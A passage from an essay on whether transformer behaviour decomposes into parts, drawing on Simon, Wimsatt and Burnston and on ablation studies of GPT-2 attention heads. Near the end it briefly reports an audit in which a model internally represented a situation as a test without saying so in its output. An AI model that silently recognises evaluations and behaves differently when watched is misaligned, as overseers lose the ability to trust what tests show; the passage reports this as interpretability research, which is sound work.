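In a nearly decomposable system, the parts fall into groups, and interactions within a group are much stronger than interactions between groups. The economist Herbert Simon illustrated this in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will have almost the same temperature after a few hours. The differences between rooms take days to disappear.

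Simon concluded that each group of components in a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and depends on them only through aggregate quantities over long periods. In a building, for example, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the temperature of the whole building over long periods.

A transformer does not settle over time in this way, but the idea carries over to ablation if interactions take the place of heat flows. Suppose that ablating any one of four heads lowers the logit difference by 1, and that the heads interact only in pairs, with these values:

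| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | – | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *b* | 1.0 | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *c* | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 1.0 |
| *d* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | – |

The heads form two clear blocks, *ab* and *cd*. Ablating all four lowers the logit difference by 4 for the single effects plus 2.4 for the six interactions, or 6.4. Now blur the blocks by spreading the same 2.4 evenly, so that every pair has an interaction of 0.4. The joint loss is still 6.4, but smaller experiments predict it less well:

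| Prediction of the joint loss (6.4) | Clear blocks | Blurred blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four single losses | 4.0 (38% too low) | 4.0 (38% too low) |
| Loss for *ab* plus loss for *cd* | 6.0 (6% too low) | 4.8 (25% too low) |

Near-decomposability therefore justifies studying groups separately, but not single units, because studying units one at a time misses just as much of the joint loss in both cases.

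Weak interactions can also add up if there are enough of them. If the groups are the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, 792 pairs of attention heads lie within a layer and 9,504 pairs span two layers. Interactions between layers could each be a tenth as strong as those within layers and still be larger in total, provided they had the same sign.

Simon accepted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable ones, but thought they were common in nature because they are quicker to build. In his parable, two watchmakers assemble watches of 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever its maker stops to answer the telephone. One watchmaker adds parts individually, while the other builds stable subassemblies of ten. If the chance of interruption is 1% at each part, the watchmaker who adds parts individually needs about 4,000 times as long per watch.

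Training a neural network starts with every unit in place and adjusts all the weights together, and an interruption does not undo the changes already made. Simon's argument therefore gives no reason to expect blocks in a trained network, although training might produce them for other reasons.

### Wimsatt's four conditions

The philosopher William Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, sets four conditions that a property of a whole must meet to be a mere aggregate of its parts' properties:

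- *Intersubstitution*: swapping parts, or replacing them with equivalent ones, leaves the property unchanged.
- *Size scaling*: adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property.
- *Decomposition and reaggregation*: taking the system apart and reassembling it in different groupings leaves the property unchanged.
- *Linearity*: the parts do not cooperate or inhibit one another in producing the property.

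Mass meets all four. Volume does not, because salt dissolved in water takes up less room than the salt and the water did separately.

Whether the logit difference meets the four conditions depends on what counts as a part. If the parts are the outputs that the heads have already written to the final residual stream, and the rescaling factor is fixed, all four conditions hold because each output makes a fixed contribution to a sum.

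The result changes if the parts are working heads, which compute new outputs when their inputs change. Intersubstitution still holds within a layer, where all heads read the same stream and their outputs add, so swapping two heads has no effect. It fails between layers, where, for example, name-mover head 9.9 would be of little use if moved to layer 0, before the S-inhibition heads have marked the repeated name.

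Size scaling holds only in the loose sense that the logit difference is still a number after an ablation. A head does not add a fixed amount to it, and Aghilar and colleagues found that head 9.6 can even switch between raising and lowering it.

The decomposition and reaggregation condition also fails. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the loss from ablating the name-movers and the backups together was more than twice the sum of the losses from ablating each group separately. Linearity fails because S-inhibition heads change where the name-movers attend, and because backups contribute more when the name-movers are ablated.

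Wimsatt warns that aggregativity often depends on something the researcher has held constant without saying so. For example, the total amplification of ideal amplifiers in series is the product of their separate amplifications, whatever their order. The order matters if some of the amplifiers run in parallel, or if they are real amplifiers, which distort very weak and very strong signals. Measuring direct effects in a transformer also holds the other units' outputs constant, so it makes the heads look additive whether or not they are.

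### Functional localisation fallacies

In *Aggregativity* (1997), Wimsatt recommends using the four conditions to choose between ways of dividing a system into parts. The better a division meets them, the simpler the resulting theory. His 2006 paper gives an example from genetics. To predict how one gene evolves alongside nine others, with two versions of each, a geneticist may need 1,023 equations to track the combinations in eggs and sperm. If the versions of different genes occur independently, 10 equations are enough, and if their effects on fitness also add, one is enough.

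A division that saves this much work is easy to overrate. Wimsatt's *functional localisation fallacy* is to conclude, because a division is revealing, that the parts it picks out are all that matter. One of his examples is the claim that genes are the only units of natural selection. Calling a transistor a Donkey Kong transistor is a different mistake, because it gives the part the wrong function. Some of the model's backup components lie outside the IOI circuit, so someone could describe every head in the circuit correctly and still commit Wimsatt's fallacy by concluding that the other heads are irrelevant.

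Wimsatt compares the fallacy to mistaking a curve for a straight line because a short stretch of it looks straight. The bound derived by Vaidyanathan and colleagues implies that patching between nearly identical prompts risks the same mistake.

### Aggregate, composed and evolved systems

Wimsatt's paper builds on a classification that the biologist Richard Levins proposed in 1970. In an *aggregate* system, the properties of the whole are statistics of the parts, such as an average. In a *composed* system, such as an engineer's circuit, the arrangement matters, but a researcher can describe each part completely by studying it in isolation. In an *evolved* system, the parts have developed together, and it may be hard to decide what the relevant parts are.

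A trained transformer has features of an aggregate, a composed system and an evolved system. The final sum of recorded contributions is an aggregate. The heads resemble the parts of a composed system in one respect, because each computes a fixed function of its inputs, which a researcher can read from the weights without running the rest of the model. But training shaped all the heads together, as in an evolved system, and heads are not guaranteed to be better parts than neurons, directions or larger groups.

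In *Emergence in the brain, Part I*, an essay based on the 2022 book *The Entangled Brain*, the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa argues that lesion studies and much brain imaging assume near-decomposability. Under this assumption, researchers expect to derive the function of a whole circuit from the functions of its regions. Pessoa calls the circuit's function emergent when the regions' separate functions do not approximate it well.

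Pessoa's example is fear extinction, in which an animal learns that a light no longer predicts a shock. If extinction is emergent, researchers who studied each responsible region alone would not discover that the regions produce it together, even if an oracle had told them which regions to study. Pessoa therefore recommends recording from many regions at once and asking what they compute collectively.

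This is a good reason to doubt that the brain is nearly decomposable, but it does not settle the question. The essay does not compare interactions within regions to those between them, and its test for emergence is easy to pass. Wimsatt points out that a coil, a capacitor and a resistor can form an oscillator although none of them oscillates alone. Engineers can still calculate the oscillator's frequency from the properties of the parts and how they are connected. If we cannot infer F from isolated parts, this may show only that their arrangement matters.

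Brain regions may also be the wrong groups. Simon noted that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions over long distances, so the members of a tightly coupled group need not be neighbours.

### Additive writing and nonlinear reading

Heads write to the residual stream by addition, which seems to favour decomposability, but later heads do not read it additively. How much attention a head pays from position i to position j depends on a score that multiplies the streams at the two positions:

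score = xᵢᵀ W xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the two stream vectors, W is a fixed matrix, and a constant scaling factor is left out. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Wang (2026) expands this product to show how an earlier head can influence the score through either position or both.

Suppose that each stream is a single number, that W is 1, and that the rest of the model contributes 1 at each position. One earlier head adds 2 at position i, and another adds 3 at position j, so the score is 3 × 4 = 12. Removing the first head lowers the score to 4, removing the second lowers it to 3, and removing both lowers it to 1. The separate losses are 8 and 9, which sum to 17, but the joint loss is 11, so the interaction is −6. Although each head only adds to the stream, their effects on the score interact because the later head multiplies the values at the two positions.

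The algebra does not show how much such interactions matter in practice. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, few later attention layers responded, but some measured pairwise interactions are very large.

### Communities of attention heads

If trained transformers are nearly decomposable, their heads should fall into groups. Wang looked for such groups using only the weights. For each pair of heads in different layers, the *coupling coefficient* measures how far the directions that the earlier head writes overlap with those that the later head reads:

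C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is now the earlier head's writing matrix, R is the later head's reading matrix, and the bars denote a matrix's overall size. C is 0 if the later head reads nothing the earlier one writes. For randomly oriented heads, C² averages 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream. Each pair of heads has three coefficients, one each for the earlier head's influence on the later head's queries, keys and values. Queries and keys determine where the later head attends, and values determine what it copies.

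Averaged over these three routes, 47% of the couplings in GPT-2 small were well above chance and 42% were well below it. Before training, only 2–3% were that far from chance on either side. In two Pythia models that Wang followed through training, strong couplings appeared within the first thousand steps and most of the unusually weak ones appeared later. Training therefore makes the possible connections between heads very uneven, as near-decomposability requires.

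Uneven connections need not form separate groups, however. Of the 28,512 possible links between heads in GPT-2 small, Wang kept the 1,051 that were strongest relative to others of the same kind and layer separation. A standard community-detection algorithm then placed 133 of the 144 heads in five communities of 19 to 38 heads. Each community spans at least eight of the twelve layers, so grouping heads by layer would have been wrong here.

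The division had a *modularity* of 0.283. Modularity is the share of link weight that falls inside communities, minus the share expected by chance given how many links each head has. If links are distributed roughly in proportion to community size, about half of the link weight still runs between communities, so the communities are not sharply separated. An algorithm that searches for the best division can find a modularity of about 0.28 even in a random, unweighted graph with as many heads and links. Better evidence that the communities are real is that ten runs of the algorithm gave similar divisions, and that one community contained all five heads that Wang had separately identified as induction heads.

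Wang tested that community by ablation. Each prompt was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and the measure was how much lower the model's loss was on the copy than on the original block. Wang mean-ablated several sets of heads and compared each with five random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer:

| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Copying gain destroyed | Median for random sets |
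|---|---|---|
| 5 induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Other 24 heads in the community | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community (30 heads) | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The community clearly matters for copying, and Wang is right that the induction heads alone do not account for the whole effect. The evidence that the 24 other heads matter by themselves is weak, since one random set of that size destroyed 36.1%.

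The results also directly test decomposition and reaggregation, which fails because the sum of the separate effects can be smaller or larger than the joint effect. The separate effects of ablating head 4.11 and the other 24 heads sum to 15.4% of the gain, but ablating them together destroys 72.9%, perhaps because other heads can supply the previous-token signal when 4.11 is missing. For those 25 heads and the five induction heads, the separate effects sum to 133.7%, but ablating them together destroys only 94.7%. Some of that shortfall is inevitable, because an ablation cannot destroy much more than the whole gain.

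Wang repeated the ablation in five other models, and the controls gave weaker support in some of them. In GPT-2 medium, ablating the community destroyed 93.4% of the gain, while ablating random sets destroyed 2.0%. But in GPT-Neo, ablating random sets matched by layer destroyed 97.1%, so the test was uninformative, as Wang acknowledges. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, too many for a separate control set with the same number in each layer. Half of the heads in the layer-matched controls therefore came from the community, and ablating these controls destroyed 90.5%. Ablating controls drawn only from outside the community destroyed 2.9%, but these controls did not match its distribution across layers.

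Even the clearest results show only that copying needs the community, not that the community works independently. Wang did not test whether copying survived the removal of the other 114 heads of GPT-2 small. Ablating the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, so its heads do more than copy. A division that puts each head in one community may hide such overlaps. *Functional Organization, Functional Analogy, and Functional Inference* (Wimsatt, 1997) notes the same problem in bodies, where the small blood vessels near the skin belong to both the circulation and temperature control.

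Whether a network appears separable can depend on how it is divided. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that syntax and semantics in Pythia models were hardest to separate when the parts were single neurons and easiest when they were general linear subspaces. More flexible parts have an advantage here, but the paper evaluated them on sentences not used to find them. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) requires parts to differ in structure and preserve a classifier's decisions near the boundaries between classes. It reports that language and vision models differ, and that current methods fail on vision models. This failure does not prove that vision models have no such parts.

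### Measuring how far a behaviour decomposes

Decomposability is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on the behaviour and the proposed groups. Wimsatt suggests allowing each condition to fail by up to a stated tolerance. Combined ablations provide a suitable measure. Divide the units into groups G₁ to Gₖ, choose many random sets of units M that cut across the groups, and compare the loss from ablating each set with the sum of the losses from ablating its members group by group:

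ε = average of [D(M) − Σᵢ D(M ∩ Gᵢ)]² / variance of D(M)

Here M ∩ Gᵢ is the part of M that lies in group Gᵢ. Separate experiments on the groups predict every joint loss exactly if ε is 0, and no better than the average loss would if ε is 1 or more. With five groups and 1,000 random sets, the test needs at most 6,000 ablations per prompt, fewer than the 10,296 needed for every pair of heads in GPT-2 small.

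The metric should not have a ceiling, as the copying gain does, because a ceiling can make independent groups appear to interact. Researchers should also state how large the random sets are, since a model may decompose well when a few heads are missing but badly when half are.

Two comparisons would make ε easier to interpret. Treating every head as its own group shows how well single-unit ablations predict the joint losses, and using random groups of the same sizes shows whether the proposed division is better than an arbitrary one. If ε were 0.05 for Wang's communities, 0.5 for random groups and 0.6 for single heads, researchers could study copying community by community but not head by head.

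## The holist argument and the case for functions relative to context

Experimenters who use a measure like ε treat decomposability as a matter of degree, which they can check for one behaviour at a time. Holists argue more generally that when the parts of a system interact strongly enough, nobody can explain the system by saying what each part does, so researchers should describe the whole instead. If they are right, better replacement values and more joint ablations won't help, because a single unit has no function of its own for an experiment to find.

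Holists have long used ablation as evidence. Bechtel's *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains* (2012) describes lesion experiments on pigeons that Pierre Flourens reported in 1824. Flourens found no separate places in the cerebrum for perception, memory or problem solving, and the losses grew with the amount of tissue removed. By 1950 other researchers had linked damage in particular places to particular losses, such as the loss of articulate speech, and Karl Lashley defended a narrower claim. He accepted that basic sensory and motor processing have fixed places in the cortex, but held that memory and other later processing depend on how much of the remaining cortex is intact.

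Today's holists appeal to interaction instead of the amount of tissue. Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism* (2021), reconstructs their reasoning, which comes down to two premises and two conclusions:

1. *Complexity*: the system shows context-sensitivity (what a part does can change with events outside it), dynamic interaction (what it does depends on the timing of its exchanges with other parts) and network dependence (what it does depends on the pattern of connections in the whole system).
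2. *Fixed functions*: explaining a system through its parts requires parts with fixed functions of their own.
3. Explanation by parts therefore fails for this system.
4. A global description, such as equations for the system's overall dynamics or statistics of its network, must replace it.

The behaviour of the S-inhibition heads and the backup heads shows that transformers satisfy much of the complexity premise. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the premise of fixed functions.

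### Network explanations in neuroscience

In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* (2013), Silberstein and Chemero argue against philosophers who hold that every explanation in biology must ultimately describe a mechanism. They define mechanistic explanation by decomposition (dividing the system's work into separate operations) and localisation (assigning those operations to physical parts), and argue that some explanations in systems neuroscience violate both. According to Burnston, their examples include explaining cognitive capacities, and disorders such as schizophrenia and autism, by the properties of the brain's network. They conclude that philosophers can either stretch the idea of a mechanism to cover these cases or admit that there are exceptions.

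Charles Rathkopf's *Network Representation and Complex Systems* (2018) goes further. As Burnston reports, Rathkopf thinks that "global pattern variables" explain the behaviour of large interactive systems. Three of them are:

- *Characteristic path length*: the average number of steps between two nodes of the network.
- *Clustering coefficient*: how often two neighbours of a node are also neighbours of each other.
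- *Betweenness centrality*: the share of the shortest routes between other nodes that pass through a given node.

A network with short paths and high clustering is a *small world*. Researchers have used this property to explain how fast a disease spreads, and betweenness centrality to explain traffic patterns. Neither explanation requires a separate theory of each person or junction. Rathkopf concludes that complexity calls for a "completely distinct explanatory strategy" from decomposition.

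Neither version denies that brains have parts. Rathkopf, like Silberstein and Chemero, accepts that decomposition works for some systems, and for some behaviours of a complex system. They claim that it fails wherever the behaviour arises from complex interaction.

Small-world structure is weaker support for holism than Rathkopf's examples suggest, because Bechtel uses it to defend localisation. High clustering allows neighbouring units to cooperate on a specialised task, while short paths let the rest of the brain influence how they do it. We would therefore expect a small world if brain areas specialise and still affect one another. Rathkopf's disease example also differs from a neural network. In a simple model of an epidemic, everyone catches the disease and passes it on in the same way, so little besides the pattern of contacts can explain how fast it spreads. Attention heads have different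 weights, and a map of their connections doesn't show what each one does with the information it receives.

### The argument applied to AI models

Hendrycks and Hiscott brought the argument to artificial networks in an essay for the website AI Frontiers, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They describe AI models as complex systems in which huge numbers of components interact through weak nonlinear connections. They point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain behaviour neuron by neuron. They recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons and think mechanistic interpretability should receive fewer resources.

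The comparison with weather is only partly apt. Meteorologists can ignore single molecules because molecules of the same gas are interchangeable and their differences average out. Training makes neurons different from one another, and the damage from removing the waterfall unit shows that these differences need not average out. Weather models also decompose the atmosphere into larger units, dividing it into cells and calculating how each cell affects its neighbours.

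Hendrycks and Hiscott base what they call a strong argument for their approach on ablation. Models often behave largely the same after researchers remove entire layers, and Hendrycks and Hiscott infer that components in isolation offer far less insight than the organisation between them. They give no figures, but the observation is broadly in line with the Hydra effect.

A model's ability to perform well without a layer is weak evidence that the layer lacks a function someone could state. The layer may do little on the tests used, other layers may do the same job, or later layers may compensate for the loss. The layer could still have a statable function in each of these cases. For example, two interchangeable layers might both perform the same simple operation. An overall score can also hide a serious loss on a few tasks, which misled researchers about selective units in image classifiers.

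The model's survival after losing a layer is somewhat awkward for a holist. If what each layer did depended heavily on all the others, removing one should change what the rest do and usually spoil the result. If the model carries on much as before, the remaining layers either don't depend much on the missing one or change in ways that compensate for it. Only compensation fits the holist's picture. Unchanged behaviour is consistent with both explanations, so an experimenter has to remeasure the later layers, as McGrath and colleagues did, to find out which is right.

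### The assumption of fixed functions

Burnston accepts that brains are complex in all three ways and rejects the premise of fixed functions. In Burnston's view, holists have refuted only *atomism*, which consists of two theses:

- *Intrinsicality*: researchers can specify a part's function with limited reference to the system in which it works.
- *Priority*: the functions of the parts, specified in this way, explain the properties of the system.

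The word "limited" matters because an atomist may take normal inputs and background conditions for granted. For example, a muscle fibre moves a hand only if the hand is there. Under atomism, a change in the background can stop a part from performing its function, but it cannot change *which* function the part has. The two theses together also imply that each part has one function, or very few. If a part had several, a researcher would have to refer to the rest of the system to say when it performs each one.

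Holists do seem to make this assumption. Burnston quotes a 2008 paper in which Chemero and Silberstein write that reductionism needs "context-independent or invariant fundamental parts with intrinsic properties". Rathkopf likewise criticizes a science that first develops a theory of each subsystem and then combines the predictions.

Neuroscientists have in fact often taken the atomist approach, looking for the one thing that each brain area does, and labels such as "bed unit" and "name-mover head" make it easy to think of network components the same way. The approach is also useful if each part does have a single function, because researchers can then learn the functions once and explain every new behaviour as a new combination of them.

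Burnston's alternative is *contextualism*, which keeps decomposition but gives up the fixed list of functions. On this view, a system is decomposable if researchers can say what function a part performs within a given context, and if different parts' functions vary in different ways as the context changes. Without the second condition, every part might do whatever the context required, and there would be little point in distinguishing between them.

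### Motion and depth in one visual area

Burnston's main example is the middle temporal area (MT) of the visual cortex, which neuroscientists long described as processing motion. Later experiments showed that its cells also respond to depth, and that these responses predict an animal's depth judgements much as the motion responses predict its motion judgements. Electrically stimulating MT can alter the depth judgements, so the evidence includes interventions as well as recordings.

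Describing the single function more broadly doesn't help the atomist. "Processing visual information" covers both motion and depth, but it also applies to many other areas, so it doesn't distinguish MT from them. Dividing MT into a motion part and a depth part also fails, because 94% of its cells are selective for both, and the map of depth preferences across the area cuts across the map of motion preferences. Burnston concludes that MT represents motion in some contexts and depth in others. The visual area V4 also represents several features, but both the features and the contexts differ from MT's, so the second condition holds.

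The example shows how a lesion study could produce a claim about function that is true but too narrow. Someone who damaged MT and tested only motion perception would find a clear loss and have no reason to mention depth.

Bechtel reaches a similar position by a different route. He treats localising an operation as a first approximation, after which researchers have to find out how activity elsewhere modifies it. He describes MT simply as playing a role in motion detection, but adds that its processing depends on rhythms from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Cells there fire at about 10 cycles per second when they relay information to and from the cortex, and at about 6 when they impose the slower rhythms of drowsiness and early sleep. Bechtel therefore explains a system by its parts and by equations for how they influence one another.

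Bechtel holds that area MT performs one operation, which its surroundings modulate, while Burnston holds that it has more than one function. Both patterns seem to occur among the backup name-movers of GPT-2 small. Head 10.6 kept copying names after the ablation but with a larger output, which is a case of modulation. The backup that had favoured "John" before the ablation is a better candidate for a change of function.

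Burnston also answers Rathkopf with a study that uses Rathkopf's own variables. Watrous and colleagues had people drive around a virtual town and then asked them either which shops were closer together or which they had visited first. The medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, was an important hub in both tasks. Prefrontal areas scored higher on the network measures when the question was about time, and parietal areas when it was about space. The researchers took these differences as clues to what each region contributes, so they used global statistics to *begin* a decomposition.

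This is good evidence about how neuroscientists work, but weaker evidence that their decompositions are correct. As Burnston acknowledges, most of the studies cited are correlational. One of them also shows how easily contextualism can yield uninformative function claims. Canolty and colleagues recorded from the same cells in monkeys' motor cortex while the animals reached for a target and while they moved a computer cursor through an electrode. The cells' firing followed the area's background rhythm differently in the two tasks. Burnston assigns the cells two functions, moving the arm and moving the cursor. But the experimenters had connected these cells to the cursor, and "moves the cursor" describes that connection rather than the operation the cells perform, much like the label "Donkey Kong transistor". The changed relation to the rhythm is more informative, because it is a change in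 the cells themselves.

### Whether contextualism is only a change of words

Holists have replied that the looser view succeeds by giving up everything distinctive about mechanism. *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, a sequel to Silberstein and Chemero's paper, presents mechanists with a dilemma. Mechanistic explanation fails in crucial cases such as systems neuroscience if it requires localisation and decomposition, but it may become so broad as to be trivial if it doesn't. A mechanist who accepts that functions shift with context would then describe the same facts as a holist in different words.

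Burnston, in *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems* (2022), answers that the two sides give researchers different advice. When a system reorganises itself in a new context, Burnston expects some identifiable part of it to register the context and cause the reorganisation, and thinks researchers should look for that part. A holist has to regard this search as impossible or unnecessary.

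One of Burnston's cases is a lesion experiment on mice by Wu and colleagues. A mouse received one stimulus, waited, received another, and then licked to the left if the two matched and to the right if they didn't, so the correct response to the second stimulus depended on the first. One hypothesis was that frontal areas decide whether the stimuli match and that a motor area called ALM merely carries out the response. The researchers tested this by briefly disabling each area at precise times.

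Disabling ALM while the mouse was waiting impaired its performance, and longer interruptions impaired it more. Disabling the orbitofrontal cortex had an effect only during the first stimulus. ALM was unnecessary for simpler tasks in which each stimulus always required the same response. Burnston reads these results as showing that the orbitofrontal cortex passes on the identity of the first stimulus, while ALM determines the response that the context requires.

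The effect of the lesions varied with the moment and the task, and this variation allowed the researchers to tell the two areas' roles apart. A single lesion lasting the whole trial would have harmed performance in both cases without showing how the roles differed. Holists cite this kind of context-dependence as evidence against decomposition, so their disagreement with contextualists is not just verbal, at least where an experimenter can control the context this well.

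### One attention head and a change upstream

The positions also make different predictions about artificial networks. One test case is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, a negative name-mover that lowers the logit of "Mary" on the IOI task. Two of the name-movers, 9.6 and 9.9, are in the layer before it, so an experimenter can ablate them and measure the effect on 10.7.

| Position | Account of head 10.7 | Prediction when 9.6 and 9.9 are missing |
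|---|---|---|
| Atomism | It has one function, such as lowering the logit of the correct name | It goes on doing this, or does it less well for lack of normal input |
| Contextualism | It has a function in each kind of context | It may do something else, and will do the same again whenever that kind of context returns |
| Holism | It has no function apart from the whole network | Its past behaviour is no guide, and only a description of the whole network will predict what it does |

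When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-movers, head 10.7's effect on the correct name changed from negative to positive. An atomist could attribute a weaker effect to the missing input, but a reversal is hard to reconcile with the function listed in the table.

The result does not vindicate holism either, because copy suppression describes much of the head's behaviour in both conditions. In copy suppression, a head lowers the logit of a name that earlier heads are already promoting. This description is incomplete, since it does not explain why 10.7 went on to favour the correct name, but it is about a single head and still holds after a change upstream.

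Whether the description counts as atomist is debatable. It gives the head a single function in both conditions, as an atomist would want, but it also mentions what other heads are doing, and intrinsicality allows little of that. An atomist might answer that the description refers only to the contents of the residual stream, which are the head's normal input. The experimental results are the same whoever is right. Nobody could have found this rule by ablating head 10.7 only in the intact model, because that experiment would show only that the head lowers the logit of "Mary". To learn what the lowering depends on, an experimenter has to vary what happens upstream.

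If a head's function includes its effect on the answer, that function also depends on later layers. The IOI circuit is weak evidence for holism on this point, because in the four-point test, changing an S-inhibition head altered the effect of a name-mover's output by a median of only 2.62%. That result covers one circuit on one task, and researchers have measured very large interactions elsewhere, including between the pair of rows in DNABERT-2.

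### Which changes of context matter

A holist can accept contextualism and use it to argue for holism. If a unit's function is relative to context, and the context is the exact state of the rest of the network, then stating the function requires describing the whole network.

This objection is serious because the number of possible contexts is so large. Head 10.7 has 120 heads in earlier layers, and switching each of them on or off gives 2¹²⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶, upstream states on a single prompt. If each state were a separate context, a list of the head's functions would have that many entries, and we could not infer anything about one entry from another.

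Contextualism can predict something new only if most of these differences don't matter. Let c be a context and f(c) what the unit does in it. There must be a rule g that sorts contexts into a manageable number of kinds, or reduces them to a few quantities, so that

f(c) = F(g(c))

for some function F. The researcher must also be able to work out g(c) without first looking at what the unit does in c. Otherwise every failed prediction can count as the discovery of a new context, and no result could ever go against the theory.

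Burnston sees the problem and makes the same demand less formally, asking researchers to separate the changes of context that alter what a part does from those that don't. For instance, MT represents depth whether or not an object is moving, so a researcher who finds that it represents the depth of stationary objects can expect the same for moving ones. Researchers should assume by default that a part's known functions hold in a new context, and add another function only after showing that the known ones can't account for what they see.

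For head 10.7, copy suppression proposes that g is a single number, which measures how strongly earlier heads promote the name 10.7 attends to. If this is right, that number can stand in for the 10³⁶ upstream states. An experimenter could test it by ablating random sets of earlier heads, measuring g, and predicting how much 10.7 adds to or subtracts from the name's logit. If two upstream states with the same g led to very different contributions, g would have to include something else. If researchers had to keep adding quantities until g described the entire residual stream, the holist would be right about this head.

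Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a finding about the language model BERT that shows why g has to come before the result. Researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron and found a convincing pattern. With a different dataset, the pattern disappeared and the neuron responded most to another kind of sentence. A contextualist could say that the neuron has a different function in each dataset, but it is at least as likely that both labels were wrong and that the neuron responds to something the two sets of sentences share. In that case, defining the function relative to the dataset would have hidden the mistake.

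The philosophers Andreas Hüttemann and Alan Love raised a related worry about where context ends. If researchers extend a mechanism to include whatever influences it, they may then have to add whatever influences those additions, without end. Burnston regards where context ends as an empirical question about each system, and suggests that brains may have natural stopping points, such as when one pattern of coordination breaks down before the next task begins.

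In a transformer the regress ends after exactly one step, because an attention head's output depends only on its weights and on the residual stream at the positions it reads. Once those vectors are fixed, nothing earlier affects the output. The context is still large, however. In GPT-2 small the stream has 768 numbers at each position, and any of the 120 earlier heads may have contributed to them. Researchers still have to find the few properties of those numbers that matter.

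There is some evidence that the list of contexts is short for many units. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses work by the interpretability company Goodfire, which grouped the occasions when neurons in language models fire by context and reason for firing. Most neurons had only one group. This counts against the idea that contexts multiply without limit in ordinary use. However, the groups come from the text Goodfire examined, and other text could add more. They also don't cover the artificial states an experimenter creates by ablating other units, where a neuron with one group on ordinary text might behave quite differently.

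### Absent functions, relative functions and functions too many to list

People who doubt that researchers can explain a network unit by unit may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

The strongest holist claim is that single units have no functions at all. *Emergence in the brain, Part II*, the sequel to Pessoa's essay on fear extinction, describes brain networks in which regions "do not carry out well-defined functions alone". In one example, stimuli that an animal detected produced strong, lasting activity in the frontal cortex, while activity for undetected stimuli was weaker and soon faded. A simple model with connections in both directions between visual and prefrontal areas reproduced this pattern, and no single node could account for the model's dynamics. That is a reason not to locate the lasting activity in one area, but it doesn't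 follow that the areas have no roles in producing it, since the model specifies which areas send signals to which. To show that single parts have no functions, a holist would have to fix the context and find that no statement about a single part predicts the results of intervening on it in that context.

The claim that functions are relative to context is weaker than the holist claim, and the behaviour of MT and some of the backup heads supports it. It predicts that a description of a part's function will hold within a context and fail outside it. Someone who accepts this claim can still explain a network part by part, as long as they state the context for each explanation.

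The functions might instead exist but be too numerous or too complicated to write down. Hendrycks and Hiscott make this case separately from their argument about emergence. They doubt that anyone could condense the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a paragraph. If that were possible, the model itself could probably be much smaller. A shorter explanation would also have to omit rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

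This is a strong argument against a complete explanation that a person could hold in mind, but researchers can settle for less. A 20-word sentence for each of Qwen3-4B's 350,208 MLP neurons would come to about 7 million words. Nobody would read them all, but a computer could search them for the neurons relevant to one behaviour. If each neuron needed a separate sentence for each of ten contexts, the list would grow to 70 million words, which is still searchable. Accuracy is the harder problem, because sentences about single neurons leave out interactions.

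The decisions of leading laboratories bear mainly on this last claim. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had already reported a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

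Both teams knew the methods well and had reason to want the original programme to succeed, so their change of course is meaningful evidence that a full account will not be achievable soon. Lindsey writes that such an account has proven difficult to produce. But many of the reasons in the update concern urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor them by reading their output, and investigators need to find out why models have misbehaved. A team could make the same decision for these reasons even if it believed a full account was achievable in ten years.

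The decision also doesn't favour holism over contextualism. Progress would be slow if units had no functions, if each had different functions in many contexts, or if each had one function but there were too many units. The work that the team now finds more tractable is compatible with all three. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Such descriptions can be useful without identifying the heads and neurons that produced the vector, so their success doesn't show whether those units have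 functions of their own.

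## Whether a different choice of unit removes the problem

Holists and contextualists disagree about whether neurons and heads have functions of their own, but many interpretability researchers would reply that these are the wrong units. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that neurons, heads and layers do not always correspond to single computations that people can interpret. If an experimenter divides a network in the wrong places, each ablation removes parts of several mechanisms, and the results may look context-dependent even if every mechanism does one simple thing.

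Better units could solve this problem of mixing, but they couldn't remove every interaction. If a model gives an answer only when two conditions hold, an accurate description of the model has to include an interaction between the units that represent those conditions, like the one between *a* and *b* under the AND rule.

### Superposition

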